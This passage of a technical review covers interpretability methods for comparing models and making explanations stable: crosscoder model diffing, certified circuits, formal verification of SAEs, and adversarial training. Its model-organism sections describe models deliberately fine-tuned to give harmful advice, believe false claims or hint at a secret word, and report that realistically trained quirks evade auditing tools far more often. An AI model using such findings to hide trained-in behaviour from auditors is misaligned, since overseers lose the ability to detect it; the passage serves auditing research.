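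Some of the features that the 0.6 threshold doesn't flag aren't new either. In the Gemma crosscoder with the original loss, only 13 of the 3,176 features had a ratio below 0.2, compared with 301 of the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest $\Delta_j$. BatchTopK therefore found more features specific to the chat model, as well as mislabelling fewer. The last two rows are less encouraging, because a method that labels nothing as new can't mislabel a feature as new but may still miss a change.

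Minder and colleagues also tested whether the new features affect behaviour. They added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and compared the resulting predictions with the chat model's own. Near the start of an answer, adding the half of the BatchTopK features with the higher $\Delta_j$ closed 50% of the gap between the models' predictions, while adding the other half closed 6%. In the dictionary trained with the original loss, features with a higher $\Delta_j$ did no better than the rest.

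Over full answers, however, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the gap as the part it did reconstruct. So a short list of new features is weak evidence that an update changed little.

### Changes from narrow fine-tuning

BatchTopK can miss small changes between models because it keeps only a limited number of features active. Suppose a shared feature lowers the error by 0.6 in each model and a new feature lowers it by 1.0 in one model. If there is room for only one, BatchTopK keeps the shared feature, because its total reduction is 1.2. Fine-tuning on a narrow topic mostly produces features that are left out in this way.

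Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss for the difference between the two models' activations, $\delta = h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}$, where "ft" stands for the fine-tuned model:

$$\mathcal{L}_\delta = \Big\lVert \delta - \sum_{j \in N} f_j\,(d_j^{\text{ft}} - d_j^{\text{base}})\Big\rVert^2$$

The set $N$ contains 80% of the dictionary. The other 20% is for shared features, which can't help explain the difference between the models. Part of the training text is answers written by each model, because the models' activations should differ more on these answers than on web pages.

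Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known behaviour. Six gave harmful advice after training on bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. Two treated a false claim as true, one gave hints about a secret word without revealing it, and one expressed a preference for cats after training on number sequences. For each model organism, they took the three features whose norms were most lopsided between the two models. They then checked whether steering with these features changed the behaviour and whether the texts that activated the features matched it.

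Delta-Crosscoder recovered the trained-in change in all ten models. The next best method, which also reserves part of the dictionary for shared features, recovered six. Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders recovered four or five (the paper gives both figures for one of these crosscoders). The gap between ten and six is weaker evidence than it looks because three of the four extra successes are versions of one Llama model trained on bad advice. The standard for success was also fairly loose. The cat model counted as a success even though steering had weak and inconsistent effects on it unless the prompt asked about favourite animals.

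By default, the crosscoder's training data included the text used to fine-tune the organism, when available. An outside auditor would often lack this text, but when Kassem and colleagues repeated the analysis without it for two kinds of organism, they found much the same features.

They also measured a noise floor by comparing Llama 3.1 8B with an identical copy of itself. On a scale where 0.5 means equal norms, every non-shared feature fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method produced no false difference. But $\delta$ is exactly zero for identical models, which makes this an easy test. Comparing a model with a version fine-tuned on ordinary, harmless text would show how unequal the norms become after an update that adds no behaviour of interest.

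A feature whose norms suggest it is new to the fine-tuned model can still work in the original model. When Kassem and colleagues added the harmful-advice feature to models that had not gone through the harmful fine-tuning, those models also began to give harmful answers. Their later layers could already respond to this direction, so fine-tuning may have activated an existing mechanism instead of building a new one. Steering also made the original model agree with the false claim that bakers recommend an oven temperature of 450°F, but this is weaker evidence because the direction may simply promote words about hot ovens.

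### Models with different designs

A crosscoder has separate encoder and decoder weights for each model, so it can also compare models whose activations have different sizes. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B.

Their design divides the dictionary in advance into shared features and features exclusive to one model or the other, and it fixes each exclusive feature's direction in the other model at zero. On artificial data with known concepts, it found more of the concepts exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives.

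One of the features exclusive to Qwen was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made the model produce propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and weakening it led to a more truthful answer. Llama had an exclusive feature for American exceptionalism, and GPT-OSS-20B had one that controlled refusals on copyright grounds. Jiralerspong and Bricken say they had not expected the copyright feature, which supports searching without a hypothesis.

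Researchers choose the number of exclusive features before training, so it doesn't measure how much the models differ. Two identical models would get the same number. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most exclusive features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and recommend the method as a first screen. They also stress that "exclusive" describes the representation and not the concept. Llama, for example, may encode the Chinese Communist Party's positions without having a single direction that matches Qwen's.

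Joint training removes the need to match two separately trained dictionaries, but some of the features the crosscoder learns still depend on the random seed. Across three runs with different seeds, the party-alignment feature appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared only twice.

### The same behaviour trained in different ways

Model organisms are useful because the researchers know what changed, but they can mislead if the training method makes the behaviour unusually easy to find. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 61 variants of two models with about a billion parameters each. Each variant had one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

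Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods. Six started from a finished model and trained it on example conversations, synthetic documents or pairs of better and worse answers (a method called DPO), each with and without unrelated text mixed in. The seventh, integrated DPO, added the quirk to the data for a normal stage of the model's training, which is closer to how a developer might introduce one by accident. Within each family, the researchers adjusted the training so that the variants showed the quirk about equally often.

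Even so, the quirk was much harder to find in some variants than in others. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator who used it without knowing the quirk identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average across the directly trained variants, but only 10.8% of the time after integrated DPO. Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 "students" on the answers of quirky models. The average identification rate was 16.3% for students of directly trained models and 6.0% for students whose teacher had learned the quirk by DPO on a finished model.

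The new behaviour was present at a similar rate throughout, so these are failures of the explanation. Chance in training is unlikely to account for them, since shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, although Szablewski and colleagues tried this only with the cake quirk, which was hard to find in any case. No simple rule predicted which variants would have quirks that were easy to find. Mixing in unrelated text clearly lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and left it about the same in four. Rankings of the training methods also differed between quirks, tools and base models.

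Damage from training may be part of the reason. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 of these variants with the logit lens, which translates an activation directly into likely next words. The lens revealed the quirk more clearly in variants that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and conversational ability (0.61). With only 19 variants and three quirks, the effect of damage is hard to separate from that of the quirk itself.

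Different tools may depend on different traces of training. That could explain why this seems to conflict with the finding that more realistic training hides a quirk better, given that a realistic variant should also be less damaged. The low scores for integrated DPO came mainly from activation oracles and steering, and the logit lens was an exception to these low scores on the Italian food quirk.

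Szablewski and colleagues did not test crosscoders and got little usable signal from SAEs. Their results are still relevant to Delta-Crosscoder's ten successes, because all ten model organisms came from narrow fine-tuning of a finished model. It would be risky to expect the same success rate for a behaviour that emerged during a developer's normal training. Running Delta-Crosscoder on the integrated and student variants would be a good next test.

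### Shared features with different effects

Equal norms show that a feature helps reconstruct both models' activations at one layer, but not what later layers do with it. Suppose a base model and its chat version both have a feature for harmful requests, with the same direction and length. The base model might use it to predict what kind of website the text comes from, while the chat model uses it to refuse. A crosscoder would classify the feature as shared, which would hide the important change in how it is used.

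The single score $f_j$ can also hide differences between the models, because it combines evidence from both and doesn't record how active the concept was in each. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a concept learned in chat training from an old one that the chat model now uses on different texts.

Jiralerspong and Bricken ran one test of whether shared features have similar effects in Llama and Qwen. They took a direction that makes Llama flatter the user, found the shared features closest to it, and combined those features' Qwen directions into a new direction. Adding the new direction to Qwen made it flatter the user in much the same way. This supports the match between the two models for that group of features, but it doesn't show that each feature has the same effect by itself. To show that, researchers would need to strengthen or remove each feature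 individually in both models and compare the effects on the output.

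## Proofs and training methods that make explanations more stable

An attack that replaces 15 of an SAE's 20 strongest features shows that the list can get at least that bad. A better attack might replace all 20. A failed attack is even weaker evidence, because the search may simply have missed a damaging change. A proof instead shows that no change of a given kind can do more than a certain amount of damage. If $J^*$ is the lowest overlap that any allowed change can cause, then

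$$J_{\text{proof}} \;\le\; J^* \;\le\; J_{\text{attack}}$$

When the two bounds are close, we know roughly how stable the explanation is. When they are far apart, the attack may be weak or the proven bound too loose. Every proof also covers only a set of changes fixed in advance, and a real attack or update may fall outside that set.

### Circuits that survive edits to the discovery data

*Certified Circuits* gives a guarantee against the instability that Méloux and colleagues measured, in which a circuit depends on the examples used to find it. The method works with many existing circuit searches. For a class such as "African crocodile", it takes 50 photographs, deletes each with probability 0.6, and runs the search on the 20 or so that remain. It repeats this 1,000 times and records the share of runs that select each component. Components with a share above a threshold $\tau$, set at 0.95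 for images, go into the circuit, and those with a share below $1-\tau$ are left out. The method abstains on the rest and leaves them out too. Because 1,000 runs only estimate the true shares, a statistical test accounts for the uncertainty and keeps the overall confidence at 99.9%.

The guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose someone replaces $r$ of the photographs, and let $p$ be the deletion probability. With probability $p^r$, the random deletion removes all the replaced photographs, and the search sees exactly what it would have seen without the edit. The edit can therefore change a vote share by at most $1 - p^r$. A component that started above $\tau$ keeps its majority if

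$$\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge \tfrac12, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad r \le \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p}$$

The same limit applies to added and removed examples. With $\tau = 0.95$, the limit is 1.17 at $p = 0.6$, so the guarantee covers one edit. Raising $p$ to 0.99 extends the guarantee to 59 edits.

The paper does not fully prove its theorem that a component in the circuit stays there when the method runs again on the edited dataset. One edit could lower a component's vote share from 0.96 to 0.56, which is still a majority but is below 0.95, so the method would abstain and drop the component. The proof rules out only the loss of a majority, so circuits from two nearby datasets can still differ. In practice they may differ little. Across 40 runs with different random deletions, the circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.973, although every run started from the same photographs.

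The largest guarantees for language also need caution. In GPT-2 small, they cover 8 to 59 edits to a set of 100 prompts. Guarantees against 42 or more edits use $p = 0.99$, which leaves no prompts in about 37% of the rounds. The paper does not explain what the search returns for an empty set, though that result determines more than a third of the votes. A guarantee against 59 edits also covers replacing most of the prompts with prompts for another task, when a good search should find a different circuit. The image results are more convincing. With 1,000 photographs per class, circuits with a guarantee against 59 edits were more accurate than ordinary ones on all five test sets.

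### More accurate than the model

The table shows the highest accuracy each kind of circuit reached and the share of the model's channels or edges it used. The image results are for ResNet-101, an image classifier, with a guarantee against one edit.

| Test | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Its size | Certified circuit | Its size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 78% | 83% | 70% | 95% | 34% |
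| ImageNet-A, unusually hard photographs | 7% | 60% | 40% | 94% | 34% |
| OOD-CV, unusual settings and poses | 20% | 73% | 40% | 93% | 27% |
| GPT-2 small, John-and-Mary task | 100% | 100% | 30% | 100% | 13% |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 100% | 100% | 4% | 1% of edges at 100% | 1% |

The certified circuits are smaller and at least as accurate, but their accuracy does not show that they are faithful to the model. The researchers tested each image circuit only on photographs of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would score 100%. On ImageNet-A, the full model classifies 7% of the images correctly and the certified circuits classify 94% correctly, so the circuits do not reproduce the model's behaviour. Testing each circuit on other classes would show whether it can distinguish its own class or is merely biased towards that answer.

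The method may leave out components that the full model uses. For the class "digital watch", the certified channels respond to watch faces, while many of the uncertain channels it omits respond to hands and wrists. The paper treats hands and wrists as spurious cues, but if the full model uses them to recognise watches, a circuit without them explains the model less completely, even though it detects watches better.

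The gains in accuracy also depend on how the search scores channels and on the model. With two other scoring methods, accuracy on ImageNet rose by only one or two percentage points, and in a vision transformer the certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two points. In ResNet-101, a simple majority vote over the same 1,000 rounds did worse than the 0.95 threshold, so voting alone does not explain the gains there.

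The guarantee covers edits to the discovery data, but not attacks on the model's input image or changes to its weights. It could still help compare a model before and after an update. If a component is certified as inside the old model's circuit and outside the new model's circuit, a slightly different choice of discovery examples is unlikely to explain the change.

### Circuits that match the model throughout a region

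Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved a different property, that a circuit stays close to the full model on every input in a region. The region contains all the pictures within a small distance of a few chosen ones. If $f_G$ is the model's output and $f_C$ the circuit's, the requirement is

$$\lVert f_C(z) - f_G(z)\rVert \le \delta \quad\text{for every } z \text{ in the region}$$

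To check this, the method joins the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input and uses a verifier, a program that computes guaranteed limits on a network's outputs. The search starts with the whole model and tries to remove one component at a time, accepting a removal only if the verifier can still prove the inequality.

Unlike testing a finite number of inputs, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did for language circuits, this method can establish the worst case within its region. Hadad and colleagues compared it with the same search using only sampled inputs, in four sets of experiments on small image networks. The circuits found by sampling met the requirement throughout the region in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases. The proven circuits always met it and were only slightly larger, averaging 19.2 filters on CIFAR-10, compared with 16.5 for those found by sampling.

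A second guarantee covers ablation. The verifier lets the components outside the circuit take any values that inputs in the region could produce, instead of setting them to zero or to an average. Circuits found with zero or average values passed this test between 33% and 63% of the time. Because the choice of ablation can change which circuit looks better, covering the whole range removes one arbitrary decision.

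However, a proof of faithfulness does not make an explanation unique. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. It combines six components using exclusive or, written $\oplus$, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The whole network outputs $x_2$. One component carries $x_2$ and is a perfect circuit by itself. Two others carry $x_1$ and $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and together they are also a perfect circuit, because

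$$x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$$

Both circuits match the network on every possible input but share no components, so their Jaccard index is 0. A circuit search could switch from one to the other after an update that changed almost nothing.

### Limits on an SAE's error

Ladner and Althoff applied verification to SAEs and transcoders. For each position in a sentence, they take all weighted averages of the embeddings of the word and its synonyms (their convex hull). They then take all combinations across positions, which gives one set containing every sentence that the synonyms can produce. Ten words with five synonyms each give over 60 million sentences, so reasoning about this set is easier than testing each sentence.

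Let $\mathcal{H}_k$ be a set of activations at layer $k$ that stands for these rewordings. An SAE is $\delta$-equivalent to the model on this set if

$$\lVert h - \mathrm{SAE}(h)\rVert_\infty \le \delta \quad\text{for every } h \text{ in } \mathcal{H}_k$$

The norm is the largest error in any single coordinate. For a transcoder, the error is the difference between its output and the MLP's. An attack looks for the activation with the largest error, which gives a lower bound on the smallest $\delta$ that works. The verifier finds an upper bound by trying a value of $\delta$, then lowering it when the proof succeeds and raising it when the proof fails to narrow the range.

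In GPT-2, both bounds rose in later layers. Proofs that overestimate the error can't fully explain this rise, because the attacks also found larger real errors in those layers. The gap also widened with depth for SAEs on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models.

### Training an SAE for the proof

To reduce the error, Ladner and Althoff fine-tuned the SAE for GPT-2's layer 6 with verification-aware training, which penalises the size of the whole set of possible errors that the verifier computes. Ordinary adversarial training instead adds the worst activations that an attack can find to the training data. Verification-aware training lowered the proven limit on the error by about 90%.

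This improvement depends on how large a change the proof must cover. In a separate test, every coordinate of the activation could move up or down by the same amount. The table gives the median proven limit on the error.

| Allowed movement | Original SAE | Adversarial training | Verification-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.2 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.6 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320.4 | 174.0 | 94.6 |
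| 0.5 | 51,200 | 25,600 | 18,102 |

For the smallest movement, retraining nearly tripled the limit, probably because the retrained SAE is less accurate on unaltered text, a loss that Ladner and Althoff describe as slight. Verification-aware training has a clear advantage over adversarial training only for larger movements, and at a movement of 0.5 all the limits are too large to be useful.

Only 2–3 of the 20 strongest features provably stayed in the top 20, a Jaccard index of about 0.05 to 0.08. To count these features, the verifier computes the lowest and highest score each feature can have within the set. A feature is guaranteed to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest score.

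This test is pessimistic because it considers each feature separately. Suppose one feature has the score $5 + t$ and another has $4 + t$, where $t$ can be anything from −1 to 1. The first score is always higher by 1. But its lowest value is 4 and the second's highest is 5, so the test wrongly counts the second as able to overtake the first. With over 24,000 features in the dictionary, the test could easily make many such errors.

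Ladner and Althoff attribute the low number to GPT-2's own sensitivity to paraphrases. That may be part of the reason, but the test is also pessimistic, and their evidence doesn't separate the two effects. The retrained SAE also has only about 14 active features at the chosen word, down from 74, so its top 20 must often include inactive features. A guarantee for the active features alone would be more informative.

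### Why the proof stops at one layer

To cover a whole model, the verifier would have to follow the set of synonyms through every attention layer and MLP. At each step, it replaces the exact set of possible activations with a simpler set that contains it. The simpler set also includes activations that no synonym can produce, and this excess grows from layer to layer until the limits are too loose to be of much use.

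Ladner and Althoff avoid this by treating each layer on its own, using the same ranges of recorded activations that they searched in their attacks. The guarantee holds inside the box formed by these ranges, but a combination of synonyms that they did not run could produce an activation outside it. They propose verifying each block of the model separately and checking that everything one block can produce fits inside the next block's box. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are still about five times too small. Enlarging them would weaken the limits on the SAE's error, so they suggest retraining parts of the model to produce a narrower range of activations.

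The inequality for an SAE contains only the SAE and the set of activations, so it remains true for an updated model whose activations stay inside the old box. A developer could check whether they do by running the stored paraphrases through the new model. A transcoder's guarantee would need a new proof if its MLP had changed. Ladner and Althoff did not test any updates. Many may move the activations outside the boxes, because the boxes are narrow. Even inside the box, the guarantee limits only the reconstruction error, so the new model might use the same features for something else.

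### What the guarantees assume and cost

| | *Certified Circuits* | Hadad and colleagues | Ladner and Althoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may change | A set number of examples in the discovery data | The input, or the ablated activations, within a region | The activations, within a box around recorded paraphrases |
| What the proof limits | Loss of a component's majority vote | Difference between the circuit's and the model's outputs | Error of an SAE or transcoder |
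| Models tested | ResNets, a vision transformer, GPT-2 small | Small image networks | Language models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, one layer at a time |
| Typical time | 2.4 seconds per image circuit | 3 to 90 minutes per circuit | 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer |

*Certified Circuits* is fast because it runs the search as a black box, rather than analysing the network's equations, and accepts a small chance of error. It also scores the channels on each photograph only once and reuses the scores in all 1,000 rounds, which cuts the time per circuit from about 17 minutes to 2.4 seconds. An ordinary search takes 1.0 seconds. A search such as ACDC, which decides on one edge at a time, probably couldn't reuse its work in the same way.

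The other two methods have to account for every nonlinear step they cover, so they work only on small networks or single layers. The limits were also looser for SAEs that keep only the $k$ largest scores or have a jump in their activation function, because a tiny change can switch a feature from zero to a large value.

### Training the model itself

If features are unstable partly because the model is sensitive to small changes, improving the SAE can only partly stabilize them. Another approach is to make the model less sensitive. The penalties that kept CLIP's old SAE usable also acted on the model, but they limited the effects of fine-tuning, not of attacks. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) tested whether adversarial training makes a language model easier to explain.

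Elimadi trained copies of GPT-2 small on the same billion tokens. One copy was trained normally. For the others, an attack shifted the token embeddings of some text to make prediction harder, and part of the loss was computed on that text. Such an attack raised the loss by 0.36 in the most robust copy and by 1.64 in the normally trained one. Both copies still solved over 99% of John-and-Mary prompts.

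The robust model's representations were somewhat simpler. An SAE of the same size reconstructed them with 2.65% less error, and 26% fewer features were active at the relevant words. If simpler representations meant simpler mechanisms, the robust model's circuit should also have been smaller. The table shows how faithful the circuits were when they kept different numbers of the model's 32,491 edges.

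| Edges kept | Faithfulness, ordinary model | Faithfulness, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Which model has the smaller circuit depends on the faithfulness required. At 70%, the ordinary model needs 512 edges and the robust one needs 1,000. At 85%, both need 1,000. At 90%, the ordinary model needs 4,000 and the robust one still needs 1,000. At 95%, the ordinary model needs 16,000 and the robust one needs 2,000. The ordinary model's faithfulness barely changes between 1,000 and 8,000 edges, so requiring slightly more faithfulness in that range makes its circuit much larger.

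The eightfold advantage at 95% also depends on comparing the circuits at the size where each first reaches the threshold. The robust circuit reaches 0.97 with 2,000 edges but falls to 0.92 with 4,000. If we require it to stay above 95% as it grows, it needs 8,000 edges, half as many as the ordinary circuit. Hadad and colleagues call a faithfulness test monotonic if adding components to a circuit that passes never makes it fail, and they prove that their combined input and ablation test has this property under certain conditions. The usual faithfulness score lacks this property, so calling a circuit "the smallest faithful circuit" can be misleading.

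The robust models' advantage at high faithfulness recurred. All four robust models that passed Elimadi's checks first reached 95% faithfulness with 2,000 edges. With a different training corpus, the robust model needed 2,000 edges and the ordinary one needed 8,000. The ordinary model's lead at 70% faithfulness was less consistent, and it reversed with the second corpus. Each corpus had only one ordinary model, so it is unclear how much these edge counts vary between training runs.

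The robust model also did worse on the greater-than task, where the gap between the probabilities of valid and invalid years fell from 0.67 to 0.44. The experiment measured the size of explanations, not their stability, so it doesn't show whether the robust model's features or circuits are more stable under paraphrase. That would be easy to test because Ladner and Althoff also used GPT-2 small for their paraphrases. If the robust model kept more of its features and changed its prediction less often, that would support their view that the model causes much of the instability.
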